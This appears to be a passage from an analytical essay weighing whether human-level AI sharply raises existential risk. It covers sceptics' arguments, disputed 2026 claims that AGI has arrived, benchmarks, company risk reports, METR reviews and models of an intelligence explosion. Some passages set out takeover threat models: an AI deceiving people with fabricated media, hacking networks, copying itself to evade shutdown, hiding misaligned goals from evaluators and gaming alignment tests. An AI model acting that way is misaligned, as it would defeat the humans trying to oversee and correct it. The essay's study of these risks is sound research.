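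Many of the papers define AI by comparing it with humans, often through games and benchmarks. A considerable share also describe dangerous AI as conscious, sentient or self-aware. Bareis and colleagues think AGI is more a mindset than a theory. They noticed that writers tend to switch from "AI" to "AGI" when they describe AI this way, usually without defining AGI or explaining how better algorithms would produce a mind.

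Calculations of when AGI will arrive, or how likely it is to destroy us, are very common in these papers. One author put the chance of AGI within the next few years at 5% and assumed, in line with the threshold reading, that human-level AI would pose an existential risk as soon as anybody created it. Bareis and colleagues argue that such numbers make guesses look precise and make their authors look like experts.

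Bareis and colleagues found that almost none of the papers they reviewed discuss the chips, money, infrastructure or politics on which AI depends. One of the few exceptions is by the philosopher David Thorstad, who argues that limited resources and the laws of physics would slow any rapid growth in machine intelligence. Bareis and colleagues conclude that the catastrophes the papers describe are closer to "wishful worries" than to plausible futures that policymakers should prioritise.

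The review gives no counts for most of its findings, so it's hard to tell how common each fault is. It acknowledges that critics of the field seem to publish in journals its databases don't cover. Its search for journal articles also leaves out many of the premise's best defenders, because it misses books such as Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. This omission matters most for the complaint about consciousness, since neither MIRI's argument nor Carlsmith's requires a machine to be conscious.

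Bareis and colleagues also say that nobody can prove or disprove these futures, only judge how plausible they are. Much of their evidence that these futures are implausible is about how people write about them, including the metaphors and spurious precision, but a badly written paper can still be right. The missing chips and power stations are a better reason for doubt, since an AI that took over would need both.

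### Blaming people instead of machines

Some sceptics accept that AI could do terrible harm but say that people would be the real cause. Swoboda and colleagues call this the Argument from Human Frailty, where frailty covers ignorance, carelessness, greed and the failings of organisations. In outline it runs:

1. AI poses an existential risk only in combination with human frailty.
2. People can therefore reduce the risk by reducing the relevant frailties.
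3. We have good reasons to do that anyway.
4. So there is little need to spend much on scenarios involving AGI, superintelligence or AI takeover.

Swoboda and colleagues think the conclusion doesn't follow, because people might need to study takeover scenarios to find out which frailties matter. They also doubt the premise, since several research teams might each act sensibly and still produce something dangerous when somebody combines their results. A defender could call combining them careless, but if every harmful use of technology counts as frailty, the argument becomes trivially true and gives no guidance. People may also be unable to overcome their frailties well enough.

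AGI could greatly increase the risk even if human failings are always part of the cause. Human error causes most bicycle accidents and most petrol tanker accidents, but the same mistake does far more damage in a tanker.

### Checkpoints on the way to catastrophe

The Checkpoints for Intervention Argument is the most relevant to the AGI premise because its proponents accept that AGI and superintelligence are possible and might have goals that conflict with ours. They argue that people would still have many chances to prevent a catastrophe. The psychologist Steven Pinker gave a short version when he said "don't build one" about an imaginary Doomsday Computer.

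The neuroscientist Blake Richards developed a longer version with several colleagues, including Blaise Agüera y Arcas. They argued that a superintelligence would depend on people for energy, chips and data centres, and would therefore want to preserve us, much as we want to preserve the plants that produce our oxygen. It could manage without us only in a fully automated economy, which is a long way off, and we could change our minds at many milestones along the way.

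Swoboda and colleagues list the checkpoints as follows:

- whether to build a superintelligence at all
- whether to give up control of the resources it needs
- whether to automate the whole economy
- whether to give it access to weapons of mass destruction
- whether to shut it down if it becomes threatening

The remaining premise is that people can intervene at any checkpoint they reach. The conclusion is that humanity can prevent an existential catastrophe from superintelligence.

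Eric Schmidt asked in 2016 whether people wouldn't notice a murderous AI and turn off the computers. People who consider AGI dangerous have little faith in any check made after a superintelligence exists. They say such a system could make money on financial markets, deceive people with fabricated media and hack into military networks it had no access to. It might copy itself to many places, or become so entangled with power grids and banks that switching it off would cause chaos. By 2023 Schmidt was warning of existential risk himself, though mainly from malicious people using AI.

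This part of Swoboda and colleagues' reply is vulnerable to Mueller's objection about power. They define superintelligence as superiority at nearly everything, then infer that it would find a way round each obstacle. But a copy of a large AI system needs a great many chips, housed in a building that somebody owns, and a definition can't settle the practical question of how far intelligence can overcome such obstacles. Richards's point about dependence also has a weakness, because dependence offers little protection against disempowerment, as in the hypothetical case of Tenant. Swoboda and colleagues don't raise this because they use "existential risk" to mean extinction.

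They see more promise in the decision whether to build a superintelligence, but say it will work only if people can recognise a dangerous system in advance and then agree not to build it. New abilities have appeared in AI models without warning, and developers still understand little about how their systems work. When the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in 2023, no leading AI company joined. Attitudes may have shifted since then. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has called for the industry to "pace the frontier" because he is concerned that safety work is falling behind.

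Multiple checkpoints provide less protection when the same cause can make people fail at all of them. Suppose there are five, and people have an 80% chance of stopping the danger at each. If the chances are independent, people fail at all five only about once in 3,000 times. But if they fail at one checkpoint because they are racing a rival, they will probably fail at the others for the same reason. In the extreme case, where one cause decides the outcome at every checkpoint, they fail at all five 20% of the time, the same as with a single checkpoint.

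People also don't always prevent what they can. Kapoor and Narayanan think known methods would have stopped the Hugging Face attack, which would mean OpenAI could have prevented it but didn't. The AGI premise is about how likely a catastrophe is, so someone can accept the whole Checkpoints argument and still think the likelihood is high.

AGI is unusual among these checkpoints because it comes before superintelligence. A long period near human level would give people many good opportunities to stop. If superintelligence followed within months, building AGI might be the last step people could easily refuse. In that case, the Checkpoints argument would be a reason to treat AGI as special.

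## Whether AGI has arrived, and what that does to the claim

People can stop short of AGI only if they can tell when they are getting close. Whether they can became a practical question in 2026, when four academics in February and two leading AI industry figures in September announced that AGI already existed. Many specialists disagreed, often because they meant something else by the term. This disagreement is a problem for the threshold reading of the AGI premise, because nobody can test a claim that risk rises steeply at a certain point without knowing where that point is.

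### The argument in *Nature*

The February claim came from Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment article in *Nature*. The four work at the University of California San Diego, in fields from philosophy to computer science. They start from a common informal definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do, and reject several requirements people often add. In their view, a machine needn't be perfect or master every subject, because no human meets those standards. It also needn't have a body, think the way people do or be superintelligent.

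In the university's account of the article, Erika Johnson describes three tiers of evidence. A system reaches the lowest by holding an adequate conversation, the second by winning gold medals at olympiads and solving doctoral-level problems in several fields, and the highest by making revolutionary scientific breakthroughs, which few humans ever do. Chen and colleagues argued that leading models had reached the first two tiers, and that we credit individual people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence.

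Agüera y Arcas and the computer scientist Peter Norvig had already made this claim in 2023. In *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, published in Noema, they compared the language models of the day to ENIAC, the 1945 machine now recognised as the first general-purpose electronic computer. They predicted that people would one day see those models as the first true examples of AGI, despite their faults.

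In *AI and the human mind*, a reply in *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) objected that the comparison with people is unfair. We attribute intelligence to other people because we have no other explanation for their behaviour, but we can explain a language model's behaviour by the fact that engineers built it to predict text. Vannacci would accept AGI only on evidence that this known mechanism could not fully account for what a system does. It's hard to see how any machine could pass that test, because a machine's mechanism always accounts for what it does.

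The philosopher Tim Maudlin made a related point in a comment on *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous. An enormous look-up table could in principle list a good reply to everything anyone might type. It would pass any test conducted by keyboard, yet nobody would call it intelligent, so good answers alone can't prove intelligence. Maudlin may be right about this, but his point hardly affects the AGI premise, because a machine that seized power by looking up the right moves would be dangerous whether or not it was intelligent.

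Will Conner, another commenter on the same site, raised a more relevant objection, that general intelligence may require a system to form new goals in unfamiliar situations and pursue them adaptively. Chen and colleagues reply that intelligence doesn't require autonomy, and compare current models to the Oracle of Delphi, which answered questions but initiated nothing. Such a system is very different from the machine MIRI fears, and it lacks the autonomy that Aguirre includes in his definition of AGI. So Chen and colleagues could be right that AGI has arrived, even if the danger has not. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post, criticizes Chen and colleagues for slipping from "general intelligence" to "Artificial General Intelligence". The change matters in an argument about danger because many readers associate the longer term with decades of warnings about machines that act on their own.

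### The announcements of September

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". He thought people might later date the creation of AGI to about this time, and perhaps to this model. Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) reports that he singled out Astra's ability to operate a user's computer, often at superhuman speed. Jensen Huang said a few days later that "AGI has arrived".

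Both men had products to sell. Revell's (2026) *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* reports that OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 NVIDIA chips, with 400,000 more to come. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* points out that this was Huang's second such declaration of the year. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term".

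Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales's AI institute, told Information Age he was confident that people would find trivial things an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. He is probably right. But such gaps are poor evidence about danger, because a system that fails at simple tasks can still excel at others, just as a brilliant strategist may be unable to solve a Rubik's Cube.

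Goertzel told Musser that Astra only does things he could do himself, but faster, and that it lacks a creative spark. Anyone who sets the bar for AGI at human level could take the first point as a concession that Astra meets it. Joscha Bach, another AGI pioneer, told Musser that a truly intelligent system wouldn't need to read the whole internet, and would learn better than people from far less reading. Bach's standard is about how efficiently a system learns, but the danger depends more on what it can do once it has learned.

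### How current models score

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as an autonomous system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. An AI evaluation expert at the University of Sydney objected in Information Age that what counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward. People could still check whether a system meets the definition, but published test scores aren't enough to show this. The AGI Society collected OpenAI's own figures for Astra, which include 97.6% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a very hard set of mathematics problems, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer. Such scores don't show how well a person would do the same tasks, or how much of the economy the tasks represent.

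Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI* (2023) grades systems on breadth and performance separately. Shane Legg, who had proposed the name AGI two decades earlier, co-wrote it. A general system is "Emerging" if it does about as well as an unskilled person, and "Competent" if it does at least as well as the median skilled adult at a wide range of non-physical tasks. Higher levels require it to beat 90%, 99% and then all skilled adults. The paper rated the chatbots of 2023 as Emerging, and its Competent level is close to what many people mean by AGI. Today's models are far above the median skilled adult at mathematics but less dependable at open-ended research, so whether they count as Competent depends on which tasks are included.

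*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) sets its criteria in advance. It defines AGI as AI that matches the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and divides the score equally among ten domains taken from the psychology of human intelligence, including reasoning, working memory and visual processing. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored about 57%, with zero for storing long-term memories. The total can mislead readers interested in danger, because a system that was perfect in nine domains but couldn't form lasting memories would score 90% and yet struggle to carry out a plan over several years.

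ARC-AGI-3 tests how efficiently a system learns by putting it in unfamiliar interactive environments, where it has to work out the goal and the rules without instructions. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard set-up. The AGI Society reports that the model scored 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. The 37-point gap comes from the software around the model, so a model that misses a threshold could later pass it without further training. Astra also used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of the levels. ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the test, says it is not claiming that Astra is AGI.

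The AGI Society also checked Astra against a long list of older proposed tests, from Turing's imitation game to ten tasks set by Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, who would treat success at eight as strong evidence of generality. It found that no test was generally accepted and that nobody had tried Astra on several of them. For Turing's game, the society relied on results from earlier GPT models. In one result that Johnson mentions, from March 2025, people judged GPT-4.5 to be human 73% of the time, much more often than they judged the actual humans to be human.

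| Standard | What a system must do | Where current models stand |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Show flexible competence, up to expert level, in many fields | Met by February 2026 |
| OpenAI's charter | Outperform humans at most economically valuable work | Not settled by published tests |
| Levels of AGI, "Competent" | Match the median skilled adult at a wide range of non-physical tasks | Depends on the tasks |
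| Hendrycks and colleagues | Match a well-educated adult in ten domains | GPT-5 reached 57% in 2025 |

Two people could agree on all of these scores and still disagree about whether AGI exists. Depending on the definition, it arrived in 2023, in 2026 or not yet. Chen and colleagues accept that "any exact threshold is inevitably arbitrary". That is reasonable for intelligence, but a defender of the threshold reading can't say the same about risk, at least if they claim that something important changes at AGI in particular.

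### Three explanations for the lack of a catastrophe

If the announcements were right, AGI has existed for at least three months, and humanity hasn't lost control of its future. There are three ways to explain this. AGI may not be the point where risk rises sharply. The risk may have risen sharply without yet leading to a catastrophe. Or today's systems may meet some definitions of AGI, but not the one that the argument for danger requires.

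If AGI was never the threshold, danger should depend on particular abilities and circumstances, and it shouldn't jump as models meet successive definitions of AGI. A model would become more dangerous if it improved only at hacking, but not if it improved only at poetry and geometry. The agent incidents of 2026 fit this view well, since they involved both skill at hacking and lax containment. The argument in *Defining dangerous AI* that a system's generality is a poor guide to its influence also fits this view well.

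If the risk has already risen, near misses should become more frequent and more serious, and evaluators should find that safety margins are shrinking. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, thinks Anthropic has avoided an incident as severe as the attack on Hugging Face partly by luck. Anthropic's own ratings have moved in the expected direction. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) records that the company then rated the risk of its models helping to cause a catastrophe through their own actions as "very low but not negligible". By August 2026 Anthropic had raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary for people who work in cybersecurity. That is one step on a rough scale, and the rating would also rise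 if the danger came from particular abilities and had nothing to do with AGI.

If today's systems aren't AGI in the relevant sense, they must lack something the argument depends on. For MIRI this would be the ability to do AI research well enough to produce a superintelligence. We should then expect a fairly quiet period until a system gains that ability, and rapid change afterwards. The weakness of this explanation is that defenders could use it forever. If they decide that any system that does no great harm was never AGI, no evidence can count against the premise until it is too late to matter. They can avoid this by saying in advance which ability is missing and how they would recognise it.

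Some people think AGI was never the threshold for catastrophic risk, and others think today's systems aren't really AGI. Both groups can agree that the range of abilities these systems have isn't enough for catastrophe, but they disagree about whether more general ability would supply what is missing.

### Why survival so far is weak evidence

Each month without a catastrophe is only weak evidence against the AGI premise. Suppose someone gives equal odds to two hypotheses, one that AGI is harmless and the other that it brings a 50% chance of catastrophe within ten years, with the danger constant throughout. If AGI arrived in September 2026, the chance of getting through the first three months is 100% on the harmless hypothesis and about 98% on the dangerous one. Surviving those months should therefore lower this person's confidence in the dangerous hypothesis from 50% to about 49.6%. If AGI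 arrived three years ago, surviving until now should lower it to about 45%.

Survival counts for much more against a theory on which catastrophe follows quickly. If such a theory gave a 90% chance of catastrophe within the first year, three quiet years would reduce confidence in it from 50% to 9% or less. Hardly anyone defends that theory about systems like the early chatbots. In the main argument, the danger comes from superintelligence, so both sides expect a quiet period after AGI. A system waiting until it could win would also be quiet. Extinction would leave nobody to record it, and philosophers disagree about how much survivors can infer from having survived.

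An uneventful period after a model's release does provide evidence about what that model can do. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models and reviews companies' claims about them, has relied on such evidence twice. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, but said it would have been less confident if the model hadn't already been in public use for weeks without a major incident or a dramatic new ability. In a separate review of the danger that Anthropic's models might automate research, METR (2026) said it would probably have rejected the company's conclusion on the company's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion partly because nobody had since reported that the model had automated any key field.

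This reasoning works much better for abilities than for motives, because huge numbers of people test what each new model can do and publish the results. METR was uncertain whether Opus 4.6 could hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's assessment, and a few uneventful weeks would not settle that. They are also weak evidence about models that companies haven't released. Within days of the September announcements, OpenAI announced a result on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow. The AGI Society notes that an internal model more capable than Astra found the proof, which Astra then formalised and verified. If AGI requires a breakthrough like that, the first AGI may have been a system the public couldn't use.

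### Low risk because of limited ability

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) gives several reasons to think that misalignment in its models won't lead to catastrophe. They include the claims that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably limit many of the harms.

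Anthropic asked METR to review this part of the report. In their October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as their best guess that the risk was low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, rather than on the safeguards or how Anthropic had trained the models to behave. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Their review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication, but didn't redact anything.

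Jurkovic and colleagues think the risk is low mainly because the model's capabilities are limited, a reason that would not apply to a more capable model. Their judgement therefore fits best with the explanation that today's systems still lack something the argument for danger requires. It also supports part of the AGI premise, since it implies that risk will rise with ability unless safeguards and training improve. It doesn't show that this ability is generality or that the rise will be sudden, though Anthropic lists among its report's limitations that relevant capabilities "might change suddenly with scale".

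Nobody can say precisely how far current models are from the missing abilities. In June METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5, then a new Anthropic model, on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model METR had evaluated had solved before, and METR could not use its existing tasks to set an upper limit on the model's abilities. But the model misread subtle instructions and, on an open-ended research task, focused on the wrong measures of success. METR concluded that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

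In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) is more pessimistic about the evidence in general, saying there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but training may have taught the models to do well on those tests. Cotra thinks it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even a few months ahead.

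### Safety thresholds that don't mention AGI

If AGI were a recognisable threshold, we might expect AI companies to build their safety rules around it. OpenAI did something like this in its 2018 charter, promising that if a safety-conscious project came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. The charter suggested a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger. It would be hard to hold OpenAI to this promise when its own chief executive calls AGI "very poorly defined".

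The companies' safety frameworks instead set thresholds for particular abilities. Anthropic's safety policy has one for automating AI research and development and another for helping to create novel biological and chemical weapons. The company's August report describes recent changes to both. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracked biological and chemical risks, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. Google DeepMind's framework that year covered weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and AI research, and included a separate approach to misalignment. Under any of these frameworks, a company could build an AGI without crossing a threshold, or cross one with a system far short of AGI.

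Thresholds for individual abilities are useful because developers can test whether a model helps a novice make a pathogen, but they can't test for AGI until they agree what it is. Such thresholds also catch narrow but dangerous systems, such as the virus designer that worried Carlsmith. But they may miss a danger that comes from combining abilities. A system could be fairly good at hacking, persuasion, finance and planning, stay below every threshold, and still be harder to contain than a specialist that exceeded one of them. People who think breadth is dangerous in itself have reason to want a threshold for combinations of abilities, but that would be nearly as hard to define as AGI.

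Specific thresholds can be hard to recognise too. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November with much greater access to Anthropic's data, agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic's best tests built from research tasks were no longer informative because the models did too well on them.

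Of these thresholds, the one for automated AI research comes closest to AGI. It covers a single occupation, but the work is so varied that a model able to do all of it would have much of the breadth people expect of an AGI. This threshold is also the closest to the step from AGI to superintelligence, on which the main argument depends.

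## Whether human-level AI would quickly lead to superintelligence

Few writers think that AI with merely human abilities could defeat humanity, so the claim that the risk rises sharply once AGI is built depends largely on how soon superintelligence would follow.

### The feedback loop

A company can improve its AI by using more computing power or by developing better software, which here includes training methods, network designs and training data. Until recently, people did all the research behind better software. If AI took over that research, each improvement would let the same chips run more copies of the AI, or smarter ones, which would then find the next improvement sooner.

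Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson examined this loop in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a report for the research organisation Forethought. They concentrated on software because a company can run new software on chips it already owns. This focus addresses an objection sceptics often raise, that AI couldn't get better chips built fast enough to cause an explosion.

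Using AI to improve AI doesn't guarantee that progress will speed up, because researchers tend to find the easy improvements first. *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, by the research group Epoch AI, uses Ajeya Cotra's names for the two possible outcomes. Progress accelerates in a "foom", where an improvement in AI software leads to a more than proportional improvement in the research AI does next, and slows in a "fizzle", where the resulting improvement is less than proportional.

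### The simplest growth model

The simplest model has one important number, r, the number of times software performance doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. Cumulative research effort is all the research done on the problem so far. Software performance doubles when the same results require half the computing power.

If r is 2, cumulative effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/2), or about 1.41, for software to double once. Each doubling therefore takes 41% more work than the one before, because ideas are getting harder to find. But if AI does the research, the previous doubling also doubled the workforce, so the next one takes only about 0.71 times as long and progress speeds up. For any r, each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the last and has twice the workforce, so the time it takes is multiplied by 2^(1/r) ÷ 2, or 2^(1/r − 1).

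If the first doubling takes 12 months, the model gives these results:

| r | Second doubling | Third doubling | Time for ten doublings (about a thousandfold gain) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 24 months | 48 months | About 1,000 years |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 10.7 months | 9.5 months | About 6 years |
| 2 | 8.5 months | 6 months | About 3 years and 4 months |

Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if r is below 1. If r is 2, the model implies infinitely many doublings within about 41 months. That can't happen, so the model must stop applying before then, but it doesn't show when.

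The starting speed matters too. If automating research cut the first doubling to one month, the first five doublings would take only 31 months (1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16) even with r at 0.5, so a fizzle could begin with a few years of very fast progress. Nobody knows how many doublings separate AGI from superintelligence. Good guessed that double the money would buy an ultraintelligent machine, which amounts to roughly one doubling.

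### Estimates of r

To estimate r, researchers choose a type of software and measure how much less computing power it needs each year to reach a fixed level of performance. They compare this with the growth in research effort, which they often measure by counting the people who work on the problem. If cumulative effort doubled twice while the software's efficiency doubled three times, r would be 1.5.

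Some of the best data come from computer vision, where Epoch AI's researchers estimated r at about 1.4. They estimated about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish. Eth and Davidson concluded that the feedback could well be strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. In later work in 2025, Davidson started from the vision estimate, made adjustments in both directions, and settled on a median of 1.2 for AI research as a whole, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. At the bottom of that range progress would slow sharply, with each doubling taking nearly three times as long as the one before, while at the top it would speed up sharply, with each doubling taking about 60% as long.

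*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a forum post, compares estimates for vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and language models, and describes problems with applying the model in practice. One problem is that companies' computing power grew along with their staff. An estimate based only on the number of researchers attributes all the progress from the extra computing power to them, so it may be too high for a future in which AI multiplies the researchers but not the chips.

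### Thorstad's objections

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues against the claim that self-improving AI would quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He thinks that predicting such long, accelerating growth requires very strong evidence and that supporters of the claim haven't provided it. For example, the philosopher David Chalmers assumed that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent machines. In the model above, that would be an assumption about r.

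Thorstad argues that good ideas get harder to find. Keeping up Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, took about 18 times as many researchers by the 2010s as in the early 1970s. This difficulty is real, but r, the number of times output doubles for each doubling of research effort, already accounts for it. An eighteenfold increase is just over four doublings of effort, and the number of transistors doubled about twenty times over the same period. That would put r for chips at around five, far above the level needed for acceleration. So the growing difficulty of finding ideas doesn't refute the loop unless it increases faster than the workforce.

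He also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the resources people put into it. Exponential growth in computing power has brought roughly steady gains in chess, Go and weather forecasting. This is a stronger objection, because the growth model describes software efficiency, and a thousandfold gain in efficiency needn't make an AI a thousand times as intelligent. But even if each doubling of efficiency brings the same gain, progress can accelerate if the doublings come faster. If every doubling added 50 points to a chess program's rating and r were 2, the program would gain its first 50 points in 12 months, the next 50 in 8.5 months and the next 50 in 6.

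Another objection is that computing power will eventually stop growing, because engineers can't shrink transistors forever and new factories cost more and more. A software loop could sustain progress for a while despite this, but software must also have limits, and nobody knows how far today's methods are from them.

Thorstad also argues against a stronger claim than the threshold reading requires. A short burst of growth might make an AI much better than the best people at research, strategy and persuasion, even if the growth then stopped. His arguments give good reason to doubt growth without a foreseeable end, but most are weaker against a burst of five or ten doublings. The exception is his objection that a single bottleneck could hold up the whole process, which also applies to a short burst.

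### Computing power and experiments as bottlenecks

AI researchers have to test their ideas, and large tests use many chips for weeks. If AI gave a company a thousand times as many researchers but no more chips, most of the researchers might spend their time waiting for results.

How much this matters depends on how well thinking can replace experiments. If research needs the two in fixed proportions, extra thinking adds nothing once all the computing power is in use. If better thinking can reduce the number of experiments needed, the loop can continue. A common middle assumption, the Cobb-Douglas model from economics, raises each input to a power and multiplies the results. If both inputs matter equally, with a power of one half each, and computing power stays fixed, a hundred times as much thinking speeds up research tenfold.

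Under that assumption, doubling the AI workforce raises research effort by a factor of only about 1.41, so r has to exceed 2, rather than 1, for progress to accelerate. If r is 1.4, the vision estimate, each doubling takes about 16% longer than the last.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) tries to find out which assumption is right, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In its basic model, researchers and computing power can replace each other well enough for the loop to continue. In a second model, which accounts for the growing size of the experiments needed to test ideas at the frontier, they can't. The result depends on which model is used, and the data, which cover only four companies, can't settle that choice.

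People who expect an intelligence explosion reply that more efficient software reduces the compute needed for an experiment of a given size, so a fixed number of chips can run more experiments. They add that better researchers choose more informative experiments, find bugs before a run starts and stop failing runs early. Both save compute, but they help less if the important experiments have to be as large as the newest models.

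Some algorithmic improvements help mainly at large scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with made-up numbers, in which a technique raises efficiency 1.1-fold in small training runs and fourfold in runs 100,000 times larger. A company that couldn't enlarge its training runs would never get most of the benefit. Davidson accepts that this weakens the case for a software intelligence explosion, but probably not by much. He guesses that companies measure algorithmic progress every few months, and the scale of training changes little in that time, so estimates based on their measurements would include little of the gain that comes from increasing scale.

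OpenAI's researchers seem to think computing power is scarcer than staff. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that, in response to a hypothetical survey question, the median researcher would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep their coding agents, but only 30% of its computing power.

### How much research AI does

In 2026 the leading AI companies published data on AI's role in their own research. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, helps interpret these data by splitting the feedback loop in AI research into three links: better models supply more research labour, more labour increases total research effort, and more effort produces better models. A weakness in any link could stop progress from accelerating.

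OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which is mainly about the labour that AI supplies, estimates how often the company's agents finish research tasks without human help. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, their success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Between August and mid-October, the agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% at writing code for running and serving models.

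These estimates cover tasks that researchers chose to delegate. OpenAI cautioned that its researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate, so some of the improvement may come from better delegation. The agents also still depend on people for judgement. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that the researchers OpenAI interviewed criticised the agents' research judgement and credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed. But they said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, helped produce key insights for training that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. None of this gives a value for r, because a success rate doesn't show how much the finished tasks improved the next model.

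### A doubling of pace at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) comes closer to measuring the whole loop. METR's team spent 11 weeks reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), as measured by Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The estimate falls to 1.4 when they include other companies' models. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the team were confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most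 informative, so outsiders can't check the attribution to AI.

If AI has doubled the pace of AI progress, it must have multiplied research labour by much more than two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons that growth in training compute hasn't sped up, so software must be improving two to three times as fast as before. If labour and experiments matter equally, labour must have grown by the square of that, or four to nine times. Ideas have also become harder to find during the months of faster progress, which raises Cotra's rough estimate to ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve times. But Cotra's estimate relies on an assumption about how much computing power limits research, so it can't also be evidence about that limit.

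The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, doubts that AI assistance explains the acceleration in AI progress. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Anthropic's models showed a similar change only in late 2025, perhaps because Anthropic benefited from the same training method later. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* gives this some support, since progress on three of its four measures sped up around the arrival of reasoning models, when coding agents were much weaker. METR accepts that other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025, but thinks AI is responsible for most of the acceleration now. Most of the evidence that could decide between these explanations is redacted.

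Even if METR is right, a doubling of pace doesn't show what r is. In the growth model, any company that suddenly gains a lot of labour speeds up for a time, whether r is 0.5 or 2. The two cases differ visibly only later, when new models either do or don't supply labour faster than the remaining problems get harder. Davidson counts the finding as moderate evidence for an explosion. It is evidence against the most extreme version of the bottleneck argument, which says that extra labour barely helps unless computing power also grows faster. But it doesn't test the version he finds more plausible, in which computing power would cap the pace at several times today's.

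### Pretraining loss, algorithms and compute

OpenAI's data on pretraining show an even sharper change. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and its loss measures how badly the model predicts text it hasn't seen. Pachocki (2026) published the losses of OpenAI's models in *Perplexity and Intelligence* because he wants companies to agree on limits based partly on loss. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the figures for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The figures cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. The loss (in logarithmic units) fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

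A company catching up would produce a trend much like this one, as would an explosion. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years before the change. Greg Brockman described the model OpenAI trained around then as two years of research coming together at once. If the company fixed its pretraining problems, applied a backlog of ordinary human ideas and then used computing power it already had, the loss would drop quickly without any help from AI. gw doesn't claim that this definitely happened, but thinks any other explanation has to improve on it. That seems right, particularly as the fast trend covers less than a year.

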